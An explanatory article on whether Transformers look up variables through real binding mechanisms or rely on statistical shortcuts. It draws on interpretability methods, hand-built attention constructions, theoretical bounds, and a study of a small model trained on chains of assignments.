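# Do Transformers look up variables or rely on statistical shortcuts? Evidence from code and logic

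## What is variable dereferencing, and what would a shortcut look like?

In a computer program, a variable is a name that stands for a value. *Variable binding* means associating a name or role with a value so that later steps can use the pair. *Dereferencing* means retrieving the value a variable stands for, which may require following a chain of references. Logical reasoning requires the same two operations. To reason from "every raven is black" to "this raven is black", a person has to let a general placeholder stand for a particular bird and keep track of which bird it is.

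Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, write working programs and solve logic problems, although their design includes no operation for binding or dereferencing. Training may build a real lookup mechanism inside the network. Or the network may exploit regularities in its data, such as where answers usually stand and which names usually go with which values. It may also write intermediate results into its own output and read them back, or mix all of these depending on the task. A very small program shows how a lookup differs from a regularity, and why it takes some care to tell them apart:

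```
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The last line queries the value of w. The example is shortened from one in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* by Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), who trained a small Transformer on 17-line programs of this kind. Solving it by dereferencing means going from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2. Each step is a *hop*, so this is a 3-hop query. The line b = j is a *distractor*, an assignment irrelevant to the queried variable.

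There is a lazier way to get 2, which is to answer with the number on the first line. This rule ignores w altogether and would give the same answer to a query for any other variable. On this program nobody could tell from the answer which method produced it. Put one more line on top and the methods part:

```
d = 7
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The chain from w still ends in 2, while the first-line rule now gives 7. The new line is also a distractor, and a more useful one than b = j, because a distractor can expose a mistake only if it leads to a different number. A solver that confused b with w would still get 2, since b joins the same chain at j.

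The first-line rule is a *shortcut*: a rule that gives right answers on the usual data by using a feature that does not determine the answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the category, because it had learned the shapes' locations instead of their appearance. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller), and adding more images with the same layout cannot distinguish between them.

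Geirhos and colleagues add that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. Programs leave less room for disagreement, because the meaning of assignment determines the value of w.

### Memory locations and vectors

An ordinary computer needs almost no extra machinery to dereference a variable. Its memory consists of numbered locations, and a variable's name corresponds to the address where its value is stored. The same instruction fetches the value whatever the address or contents. Bindings are also independent, so if k = 2 and d = 7, they are stored in different places, and replacing the 2 with 9 does not change the 7.

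A neural network holds information in vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it usually spreads each item over many of those numbers at once. Suppose that a network has one vector for each name and one for each digit, and that it records an assignment by adding the two. After k = 2 and d = 7 it holds

**k** + **two** + **d** + **seven**.

But a program with k = 7 and d = 2 produces the same sum, so the network has kept all four items but lost their pairing. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this "superposition catastrophe" with fruit. A representation that contains only red, green, apple and pear fits a red apple and a green pear as well as it fits a green apple and a red pear. This problem has long contributed to the dispute over whether neural networks can process symbols at all.

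Multiplication can preserve the pairing. Treat the vectors as rows and store the matrix

M = **k**ᵀ**two** + **d**ᵀ**seven**.

To look up k, multiply M by **k** from the left:

**k**M = (**k**·**k**) **two** + (**k**·**d**) **seven**.

If the vectors for k and d are perpendicular, the product **k**·**d** is zero and the result contains only **two**. If they overlap, some of **seven** is mixed in, and every other binding whose name overlaps with k adds some of its own value. The amount of interference therefore depends on how many pairs the network stores together and how distinct the names' vectors are.

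Greff and colleagues attribute the difficulty to routing. They argue that in a regular network, the architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and both are fixed after training. But the route needs to change from program to program, since w may point to j in one and to d in the next. Transformers have a component that routes information according to the input.

### Inside a Transformer

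A Transformer processes text that has first been split into units called *tokens*. In a large language model, a token is typically a word or part of a word. In the programs above, each token is a single character, so "k", "=", "2" and the line break are four tokens (the spaces are only for the reader).

In a transformer, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, each token starts as a vector that encodes which token it is, and the model also supplies information about its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to a hundred or more. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector rather than replacing it. The running total at a token position is called the *residual stream*.

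Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory. Layers can write different information into different subspaces (sets of directions within the vector), where it stays until a later layer removes it. One position can therefore store both a name and a number and keep them separate.

Every layer contains a feedforward network, which handles each position separately, and several *attention heads*, which are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head matches a query at one position against keys at other positions and copies information from those that match. For a receiving position t and a source position s:

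```
query_t  = x_t W_Q      key_s = x_s W_K      value_s = x_s W_V
weight_ts = softmax over s of ( query_t · key_s / √d_k )
output_t = ( sum over s of weight_ts × value_s ) W_O
```

Here x is the residual stream that the head takes as input, the W's are learned matrices, and d_k is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In a typical language model, s is never later than t, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

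The query works like a pointer, the key like an address, and the value vector like the data stored there. This vector is different from a variable's value, though it may carry one. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. A lookup needs this separation because it matches on the name but returns the number. Suppose an early layer has copied the name k onto the position of the 2 in k = 2. At the k in j = k, a later head can then query for the position that carries the name k and copy the 2 from it, which completes one hop.

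An attention head can partly match more than one position. If two positions have scores of 5 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the head returns almost exactly one payload. If the scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the head returns a blend of the two payloads, much like the leak from the matrix M. *Attention as Binding* (2025) applies the same picture to models that accumulate keys and values over long texts, and describes their memory as a growing store of superposed bound pairs. On that account, variants that restrict attention to selected tokens suffer less interference.

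After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This is the standard loss in tutorials such as *Next Token Prediction*, and it depends only on the predictions. If the first-line rule and the chain give the same answers throughout the training data, the loss does not favor the chain.

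### Testing from the outside

Ordinary test data cannot separate a shortcut from the intended rule, so the tester has to change the data systematically. Four changes are common for programs, and all of them apply to the original five-line example.

| Change | In the example | A rule it catches | A rule that slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent renaming | Write q for k everywhere | "k usually holds 2" | First number in the program |
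| Added distractor | Put d = 7 on top | First number in the program | Last number in the program |
| Longer chain | Add v = w and query v | "Take three hops, then stop" | First number in the program |
| Held-out combination | Keep k = 2 out of the training data, then test on it | Recall of pairs from training | First number in the program |

*Consistent renaming* replaces a variable's name everywhere it occurs, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A model that dereferences should give the same answer after renaming, but so should a model that picks the first number. That rule still works under three of the four changes. The tests therefore have to be used together, and even then they exclude only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Wu and colleagues found in early trials that programs with fewer distractors or shorter chains let models succeed with surface rules, such as favouring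 the longest chain.

Failures don't prove that a model relies on shortcuts, either. A model that follows references may still fail on a long chain because it runs out of layers. An unusual variable name may lower accuracy only because the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

In the lecture slides *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, Mueller (2026) uses a mock classifier of film reviews to show the limits of testing a model from the outside. The classifier correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, but it only matches keywords, such as "great" for positive and "hate" for negative. Testing it on "The movie was not great" could reveal this, but the tester would first have to guess what sort of rule it used. The alternative is to examine the model's internals.

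### Testing from the inside

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes during a run. For example, researchers could record the residual stream at the final j of w = j in thousands of programs, label each vector with the true value of w, and train the probe on these examples. If the probe then predicts w correctly on new programs, the residual stream at that position contains the value of w in an easily readable form.

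A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Suppose that, on programs like the small example, a network copies the first-line number to every later position and never follows a reference. If most of the test programs have their answer on the first line, the network will usually answer correctly and a probe for "the value of w" will succeed, even though the network is using a shortcut.

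*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses a probe to predict, from the activations at a variable reference, which variable is being referred to. It plots the 30 most predictive dimensions, and the occurrences of each variable form their own tight cluster, however random the surrounding code. The paper takes these clusters as a sign that the model has a context-independent representation of variables, which reliable pointer-passing would require. But the token at that position is already the variable's name, and the residual stream starts from the vector for that token. Similar clusters could therefore appear in a model that binds nothing, because they show which name is present but not what it is bound to.

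A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the information may exist in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, or at another position. Wu and colleagues tried to read the complete table of variables and values from single vectors in their model and did poorly, although interventions on the same model succeeded.

An *interchange intervention*, or activation patching, replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another input, to see what it causes. On the original example it goes like this:

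1. Run the model on the base program, with k = 2. It answers 2.
2. Run it on a counterfactual program that differs only in its first line, k = 9. It answers 9. Save the residual stream at the k of j = k, after some chosen layer.
3. Run the base program again, but at that position and layer overwrite the vector with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.

If the answer changes from 2 to 9, that vector carried the number onward to the output. A model that copied the first-line number to the end would still answer 2, because the swap changes nothing on its route. The same swap at the digit on line 1, early in the network, would produce a 9 under either method, so it could not distinguish them. A swap at the j of b = j is a useful control, since the value of w does not depend on b and the answer should stay at 2.

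However, a null result at j = k would not prove that the model uses a shortcut. The model might resolve the chain from the other end, starting at w, passing along the references j and k, and fetching the number only in the last step. In that case, the vectors at the second line would never contain the 2. A different pair of programs can reveal this. The base is the six-line program with d = 7 on top, and the counterfactual is the same program with d = 5 on top and w = d in place of w = j. We transplant the vector from the right-hand side of the counterfactual's w line into the same position in the base program. If the model outputs 5, the vector already held a number. If it outputs 7, the vector held a reference to d, which the later layers resolved in the base program. If it still outputs 2, the vector made no difference at that layer.

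*Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines such interventions, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, turns them into a score. The researcher first writes down a hypothetical algorithm with explicit variables, such as "the value of j". If that variable is 9 in the counterfactual run, setting it to 9 in the algorithm's base run gives the expected output, here 9. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *MIB* rightly treats each match only as evidence for the hypothesis, since different algorithms can agree on a given set of swaps.

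A vector holds more than one thing, so replacing all of it may carry over the name, the position and the number together. *Causal Abstraction* also covers a more selective swap. The researcher uses an invertible transformation to express the vector in new coordinates, swaps only some of them, and then applies the inverse transformation to return the vector to its original form. If the researcher has found the right coordinates, this can swap the number alone.

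### Can it, does it learn to, does it do so here?

People often ask whether Transformers "can" bind variables, and they may mean any of three things.

They may be asking about the architecture, namely whether any weights exist that would let a Transformer dereference variables correctly, and up to what length of chain. A mathematical argument or an explicit construction can answer this without any training. A positive answer shows that the mechanism is possible, but doesn't guarantee that training would produce it.

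The question may instead be about what training produces. Answering it requires training a network and examining it, and the answer will apply to a particular dataset. If every program had contained its answer on the first line, the same architecture trained with the same loss could have learned the first-line rule and nothing more.

The question may also be about a deployed language model and a given task. Such a model has learned from an enormous mixture of text and code, so a result from a small network with 26 one-letter variables does not automatically apply to it. One answer probably won't cover everything the model does, either. It might have a working lookup mechanism and still complete a familiar-looking function from the names alone, or it might reach the right value only when it can write out a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps before its answer. If the model makes mistakes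 when variables are renamed, that is evidence about that model on that task, not proof that Transformers cannot dereference.

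## Can a Transformer look up variables at all?

Yes, and for a single lookup two attention heads in successive layers are enough. One can write down their weights by hand. Take this program, without the closing colon, so that the queried name is the last token:

```
k=2
d=7
b=4
#d
```

Each name has a vector with a single 1: **k** = (1, 0, 0), **d** = (0, 1, 0), **b** = (0, 0, 1). The digits 2, 7 and 4 have three such vectors of their own. The residual stream at every position is divided into three slots. Slot 1 holds the name at that position, if any, slot 2 starts empty, and slot 3 holds the digit, if any. With a blank start token in front, the program has 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14.

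The first head attends from every position to the one two places back and copies any name there into slot 2. In k=2 the name is two places before the digit, so the position of the 2 now holds k in slot 2 and 2 in slot 3. In the same way, the position of the 7 now has d in slot 2, and the position of the 4 has b. No other position has a name two places back.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects explicit recipes for heads of this kind. One of them makes a head attend to any chosen position q. The query is (q, 1) and the key at position s is (2s, −s²), so the score is 2qs − s², which peaks at s = q. The digit 7 is at position 7, so its q is 5, and positions 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant puts nearly all the attention weight on position 5.

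The second head attends from the final d. Its query is slot 1 multiplied by a constant β, its keys are slot 2, and its values are slot 3. The score is therefore β at positions where slot 2 holds d, and 0 elsewhere.

| Position | Slot 2 | Score | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 5 | Weight, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 2 | k | 0 | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.00005 |
| the 7 | d | β | 0.163 | 0.914 | 0.9994 |
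| the 4 | b | 0 | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.00005 |
| the other 12 together | empty | 0 | 0.718 | 0.074 | 0.0005 |

The strongest digit in the output is still 7 even when β = 1, but only by a small margin. In a longer program where three other variables all held 2, their combined weight would exceed that of the 7, and the head would return the wrong number. Longer inputs also require a larger β. With n positions and one match, the match gets a weight of e^β / (e^β + n − 1). To keep that weight at 99%, β must be about 7.2 for 15 positions and 18.4 for a million.

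These weights don't refer to any particular name, so renaming variables consistently doesn't change any of the scores. The names need distinguishable vectors, but the vectors don't have to be exactly perpendicular. Yang and colleagues explain that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. If no two names overlap by more than 1/4, a true match still scores at least 3/4 before scaling.

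A single layer can do this only if its size grows with the length of the input. Without the equals signs, the line breaks and the #, the program reads k2d7b4d. The task is then to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it, which is called the induction heads task. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that in a one-layer Transformer the product of heads, width and bits of precision must grow in proportion to the input length n. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width and about log n bits of precision. The proof divides the input between Alice, who knows the values, and Bob, who knows which value the query asks for. If a small one-layer Transformer could solve the task, Alice could send Bob a short summary for each head, without knowing which value he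 needs, and he could work out the answer. This is impossible because a short message can't preserve every value Bob might need.

### Chains and depth

Now let the right-hand sides contain names as well:

```
a=3
b=a
c=b
d=c
e=d
f=e
g=f
h=g
#h
```

The query takes 8 hops. The first head must now write only at right-hand sides, or it would also attach the end of one line to the start of the next. The position vectors can mark these positions because every line has four characters.

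The simplest extension repeats the second head in each later layer. The last token fetches g, then uses g as its next query to fetch f, and so on. Each result goes into a new slot. This takes one layer for the setup and one for each hop, so 8 hops take 9 layers.

But all positions compute at the same time, and the simple method leaves most of them idle. Let every line follow its own reference too. In each round, a line looks up the variable it currently points to and takes over whatever that variable's line points to:

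| | Line for h | Line for f | Line for d | Line for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | g | e | c | a |
| After round 1 | f | d | b | 3 |
| After round 2 | d | b | 3 | 3 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The distance covered doubles each round, from 1 hop to 2, 4 and 8, so three rounds resolve the whole chain. The setup layer and a final read by the query token bring the total to 5 layers instead of 9.

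Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, formalize this doubling as a theorem. Their k-hop task repeats the induction step k times. Each step finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it, where the next step starts. For every k and every input length N, some Transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, one head per layer and constant width solves the task. Twelve layers therefore suffice for 2,047 hops, whereas one hop per layer would reach 11.

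The theorem assumes that the alphabet has at most N symbols and that the network calculates with a precision of about log N bits. The functions that compute queries, keys, values and the final output at each position can be arbitrary, and can differ between positions. The result is therefore about the number of rounds of communication between positions, not the amount of computation within each position.

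Sanford and colleagues also argue that substantially fewer layers would not be enough. Their lower bound applies when k grows as a power of N, up to √N, and when width times the number of heads stays well below k. It assumes a standard conjecture about parallel computing, that machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of half the size. Recurrent networks cannot use the doubling trick because they read the input token by token. They need at least k layers, or a width that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶.

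A fixed number of layers still limits what these constructions can resolve in one pass, unless the model writes intermediate steps into its output.

### When a variable is assigned twice

So far every variable has had a single value. If a program contains x=1 and then x=2, and the query is for x, both digits have x beside them, so both score β and the head returns an even blend of 1 and 2. The correct answer is 2, so the score must also be higher for later assignments.

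The two rewards can conflict. If a match adds 10 to the score and each step to the right adds 1, an assignment more than 10 tokens back scores lower than the query's own position, which matches nothing. To prevent this, the reward for matching would have to outweigh recency over the whole length of the program. Yang and colleagues instead use a tiny recency bonus, equivalent to subtracting 1/(s + 1) from the score at position s. This bonus can never outweigh a match, but it leaves the scores of late positions almost equal. Around position 1,000, the scores of assignments on consecutive lines differ by about 0.000004, and must be multiplied by more than a million before the later assignment gets 99% of the weight.

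Chains add another difficulty. After k=2, j=k and k=9, the value of j is still 2, because j=k copied the value k had at the time. A network that passes names back from the query would go from j to k, look for the newest k, and return 9. The construction by Sanford and colleagues passes positions, and each hop searches only to the left of where the previous one landed. Starting from the k in j=k, it would find k=2, and k=9 would lie outside the search. (Their task makes no distinction between left-hand and right-hand sides, so a solver for real programs would need that as well.)

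Formal theories disagree about whether this kind of retrieval is easy for Transformers. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), the k-hop task is a star-free language for every fixed k, which means it can be defined in first-order logic over positions. But the basic version of C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting earlier positions, cannot express the task even for k = 1.

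Experiments suggest that reassignment is a practical problem too. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests it with a one-bit memory. The test strings contain write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a bit, and a read must return the bit from the latest write. A two-layer Transformer can represent the solution. The Transformers they trained, including a six-layer model with 19 million parameters, appeared perfect on ordinary test strings but made sporadic errors when ignore instructions were much more or much less common than in training. A one-layer LSTM, an older recurrent design that updates a stored state at each token, scored 100% in all 100 runs with a twentieth of the training data. Training the Transformers to attend more sharply cut their errors by a factor of ten but did not eliminate them. Liu and colleagues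 suggest that diluted attention and difficulty breaking ties are likely causes, though their analysis is preliminary.

### Compiling a symbolic program into weights

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a Transformer built to run whole symbolic programs rather than a single lookup. These programs are written in PSL, a language for *production systems*. A production system is a classical AI architecture made of rules called productions, each with a condition and an action. In PSL, a condition can only require certain variables to have certain values, and an action can only write values into variables.

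With these restrictions, the rules closely match how attention works. Each symbol in the text has its own set of variables, and each variable's value is a vector in its own subspace of the residual stream at that symbol's position. Each layer carries out one production, testing the condition by matching queries against keys and performing the action with the value vectors that attention returns. One compiler translates the PSL program into instructions for an abstract machine with symbolic queries, keys and values, and a second compiler turns those instructions into numerical weights.

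Their main example is filling in templates. The prompt gives a passive sentence with its translation into logical notation, then a second passive sentence, which the network has to translate in the same way. One program labels each symbol with its role in the template, and another generates the answer by looking up the symbols with the right roles. The network does the same with strings of random symbols, so it doesn't depend on knowing English.

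Smolensky and colleagues also prove that PSL is Turing-universal, meaning that some PSL program exists for every computable function. However, the compiler targets a modified Transformer that has no feedforward networks and whose attention selects a single position, using a fixed rule to break ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost match. This attention therefore cannot produce the blending that makes reassignment hard for softmax attention.

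### Names that never occurred in training

The hand-built head works for any name because somebody chose its weights that way. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, ask when training can produce the same indifference to names. They study templates such as

```
α=1; β=-1; print(α)    label: +1
α=1; β=-1; print(β)    label: -1
```

where variable names replace α and β. The test programs use names that never occur in the training programs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error on such names is at most

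C √(log(1/δ)/n) + C √(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed probability of failure, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of names. If the most common name turns up in one example in 50, ρ is 50. More examples alone are therefore not enough for an arbitrarily small error, because the second term shrinks only as the variety of names grows.

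The result holds for any finite set of templates, provided that no string fits two of them. It holds because attention can compare the input with itself, and renaming the symbols doesn't change which positions hold the same one. Ordinary fully connected networks provably fail on new symbols, however much training data they get.

The network in the proof is very different from a working language model, though. It has one layer and unlimited width, and training changes only the final weights, while the rest stay random. The programs also have a fixed length, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the lower bound for one-layer networks on long inputs.

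It also doesn't cover a lookup whose answer is itself a new symbol. For the simplest such task, repeating a single symbol, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that as the width of an attention-only model grows, the first steps of training bring no improvement on unseen symbols. To fix this, they add a trainable multiple of the identity matrix to the weights that copy. A similar addition to the weights that match improves learning from limited data. The hand-built lookup has the identity in both places, since it compares names coordinate by coordinate and copies digits unchanged, but a standard Transformer has to learn that from examples.

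### Shortcuts that are exact

The word "shortcut" has two meanings in this literature. The first-line rule is a statistical shortcut. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use the word for a way of computing the right answer in far fewer layers than there are steps, which can be correct on every input. Pointer doubling is a shortcut in this computational sense, and it dereferences variables correctly.

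An automaton has a finite set of states and updates its state with each input symbol. A light switch, for example, is either on or off, and each symbol either flips it or does nothing. Processing T symbols one at a time takes T updates in a row. Liu and colleagues prove that a Transformer can simulate any finite automaton exactly with a depth of about log T. The Transformer combines neighboring updates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. For many automata, a constant depth is enough. For the light switch, one attention head can average over all the symbols to count the flips, and a feedforward network then checks whether the count is odd.

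A program with a fixed set of variables is also a finite automaton whose state is the table of current values. But 26 variables that each hold one digit have 10²⁶ possible tables, and the general construction needs a width proportional to the number of states. The pointer method avoids needing that width by leaving the bindings in the text.

Liu and colleagues also trained Transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. On the switch task, accuracy fell when flips became much rarer or more common than in training. They suggest that the network learned to count the flips and convert the count to odd or even, but learned the conversion only for counts familiar from training. A partly learned computational shortcut can therefore behave like a statistical one, even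 though the complete version would be exact.

### Possible weights and trained weights

The hand-built lookup, the doubling construction and the compiled PSL programs involved no training. They show that suitable weights exist, and Smolensky and colleagues stress that their own work concerns computability, not learnability.

Training sometimes produces a similar mechanism, but not always. When Sanford and colleagues trained networks of two to six layers on the k-hop task, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the network could handle, and the attention patterns resembled their construction. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) explains how the same construction would solve two-hop reasoning problems, but calls the mechanism hypothetical because the trained model it examines learned a different one.

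## What does a small Transformer learn from chains of assignments?

Wu and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the first example program, trained a Transformer from random weights until it dereferenced variables almost perfectly. They saved copies during training and used interchange interventions to see how each copy reached its answers. The finished network follows references, but it still uses the first-line rule on the programs where that rule worked in training.

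### The programs

Each program has 16 assignments and a query. Variables are lowercase letters, values are single digits, and the queried variable is one to four hops from its number. Cut down to seven assignments, a program might look like this:

```
d=4
m=d
b=8
q=b
r=m
z=q
f=q
#z:
```

Answering the query takes three hops, from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. The other four lines are distractors. The lines for d, m and r form a separate chain that ends in 4, while f=q branches off the queried chain, so f also equals 8.

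Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 49,000 for testing. The first line of each program always assigns a digit, because there is no earlier variable to refer to. On each later line, the generator assigned a digit 30% of the time and an earlier variable 70% of the time. It chose among earlier variables with a probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a variable three hops from its number was 27 times as likely to be picked as a variable one hop away. The generator used the same weighting to choose the queried variable, then rejected programs as needed to balance the four query depths.

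The cubic weighting was meant to keep a model from finding the answer without using the query. If the generator chooses evenly, most references land on variables close to a number, and long chains are rare. A program with a four-hop query will then often contain only one chain of that length, so a model can find the answer by looking for the longest chain. Surface rules of this kind spoiled the early trials. With cubic weighting, a program usually has several long chains. In the example, r, z and f are all three hops from a number, and only the query determines which one matters.

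The network resembles GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and has 37.8 million parameters. It has 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It trained only on the training programs, making 15 passes through them in about 105,400 steps of 64 programs each. As in ordinary language modeling, the loss covered the whole sequence, so only one token in 68 was the answer.

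### From any digit to the right digit

Accuracy on the test programs rose in two steep jumps with a long plateau between them.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% after the first jump | Favors the numbers on the first two lines |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | Follows the queried chain |

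In the first phase, the network learned only that a digit comes after the colon. It favored some digits over others, but which ones it favored kept changing, and its accuracy was little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

In the second phase, the network learned two rules based on position. One was to answer with the number on line 1, and the other was to answer with the number on line 2 if that line had one. Accuracy rose above 90% on programs whose answer was on line 1 and to about 65% on programs whose answer was on line 2. If the network was near chance on all other programs, an overall accuracy of 56% implies that roughly half of the programs had their answer on line 1.

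That is a lot for one line out of 16, and it results from how the generator samples variables. If the first three lines are d=4, m=d and b=8, as in the example, the chains have lengths 1, 2 and 1, and their weights are the cubes of those lengths, 1, 8 and 1. If line 4 refers to an earlier variable, that variable traces back to line 1 with a probability of 9/10. (In the example, line 4 is q=b, the unlikely choice.) If line 4 refers to m, the new chain has length 3, and the next reference traces back to line 1 with a probability of 36/37. The earliest chain thus gets a head start that the weighting keeps enlarging. The query is drawn with the same weights, so the sampling that made the longest-chain rule useless also made the first-line rule useful.

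In one-hop queries, by contrast, the answer is a digit assigned directly to the queried variable, and it can be on any line. A program has 5.5 digits on average before balancing, so the digit on line 1 is the answer in perhaps a fifth of these cases. This explains why, during the second phase, the network did better on programs with long chains than on programs that needed a single lookup.

The second jump in accuracy began around step 14,000. By the end of training, the network was right on more than 99.9% of the 49,000 test programs, and neither the number of hops nor the line the answer was on made much difference. *Syntax vs. Semantics* attributes the general order of learning, with surface patterns before references, to competition between gradients.

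Wu and colleagues repeated the training with five more random seeds. All six runs went through the same three phases at similar times, so the plateau and the jumps did not result from one unusual initialization. However, the circuit described below comes from the original run, and the other five networks may route information through different components despite their similar accuracy curves.

### Following the number through the layers

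To trace the circuit, Wu and colleagues ran interchange interventions on the residual stream, one position and one layer at a time. Each counterfactual program differed from the original only in the digit at the root of the queried chain, so in the example b=8 might become b=3.

The relevant lines differ from program to program, so they chose the positions by role instead of by index. They patched the right-hand-side token of each line in the queried chain, the queried variable on the last line, and the colon after it. The right-hand side is a sensible place to look because the network has by then processed both the name on the left and the variable it refers to, such as q and b in q=b.

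In programs whose answer comes after line 2, the number moves forward along the chain. For the query #z the route is roughly as follows, where head 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6:

1. The 8 starts at its own position in b=8.
2. Head 6.5, with some help from head 7.7, carries it over the first hop, to the b of q=b.
3. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 do most of the work on the second and third hops.
4. By layer 10, the number is at the z of the query line. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 pass it to the colon, where the network produces its answer.

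The network therefore works from the number toward the query, the reverse of the simplest hand-built solution for chains. At each line, it can look up the value of the right-hand side as soon as that value is available.

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops. If the network had learned a separate procedure for each chain length, there would be no reason to expect the hops to share a head. Wu and colleagues take the sharing as evidence that lines at different depths store their information in a similar format, so that one head can read from any of them. An attention head runs at every position simultaneously, so it can process two lines at different points of a chain in a single pass.

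Patching copies saved during training shows that the route developed from the number outward. For one-hop programs, the right-hand-side position became important first, at layer 6, followed by the queried variable at layer 10. Patches at both positions had high success rates by about step 60,000. The same pattern appeared later for two-hop programs. The positions needed for a third and fourth hop became important later still, and patching them never had as strong an effect.

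### Names and numbers in separate subspaces

The b in q=b can fetch the 8 only if the 8's position can be identified as belonging to b. In the hand-built lookup, one head copied the name into a slot beside the digit. The trained network has no labeled slots, so Wu and colleagues searched its residual stream for directions that encode the name.

They collected vectors from right-hand-side positions, left out programs with the answer on line 1, and used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors from 512 dimensions to the 256 along which they varied most. They then trained two linear classifiers on these components, one to predict the digit on the right-hand side of the line and the other to predict the variable name on the left. A penalty on the classifiers' weights forced them to rely on few components, 10 for digits and 26 for names.

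The name classifier is more informative than a probe that reads a variable's name at that variable's own token. The token at the end of b=8 is an 8, and its starting vector contains no information about b. If the classifier can recover b there, an earlier layer must have copied it from the other side of the equals sign. In plots of the selected components at three points in training, the letters and digits separate into distinct clusters, which are clearest at the end.

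Wu and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these components. Swapping only the 10 digit components between an original and a counterfactual program changed the outcome as intended in 92.17% of cases. Swapping only the 26 name components, which should change the variable that the position represents, succeeded in 87.08%. Each swap left the rest of the vector unchanged, so the network can evidently store a variable name and a digit at one position and use them separately. Both success rates are well below the intact network's 99.9% accuracy, probably because the selected components miss part of the encoding or because the swap sometimes produces vectors unlike any that the network normally computes.

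### The first-line rule in the finished network

When the answer is on line 1 and the query needs two, three or four hops, the model doesn't follow the chain. Its first layers move the number straight from line 1 to the final colon. (One-hop programs seem to be split between this route and the chain.) Patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of these programs, from the second phase until the end of training. The second-line rule, however, faded once the lookup had developed.

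Wu and colleagues conclude that the lookup was built on top of the first-line rule and overrides it only when necessary. The timing supports this, because the copy reaches the colon by layer 2, whereas the number travels along the chain in layers 6 to 9. The copy arrives before the network has followed the chain, so it can hardly depend on where the chain ends. The number on line 1 is probably a default answer in every program, which later layers replace if the chain leads elsewhere.

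On programs of the usual length, this arrangement barely reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high at every length when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs of fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

One possible reason is that the rule depends on distance. The network uses rotary position embeddings, which make attention sensitive to how far apart two tokens are. The digit on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the final colon in a program of 16 assignments, but only 40 tokens before it in a program of ten. A head that learned to attend about 64 tokens back would miss the digit in a much shorter or longer program. The paper includes no test of this explanation.

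The errors show a gap in the lookup. Resolving b=8, q=b and z=q requires the same operations whether b=8 is on line 1 or line 5. If the network could apply its lookup to chains that start on line 1, it would have a fallback when the rule failed. Either it never learned to do so, or the default answer overrides the lookup even when the default is wrong. Training did little to correct this because the rule already answered nearly all such programs correctly.

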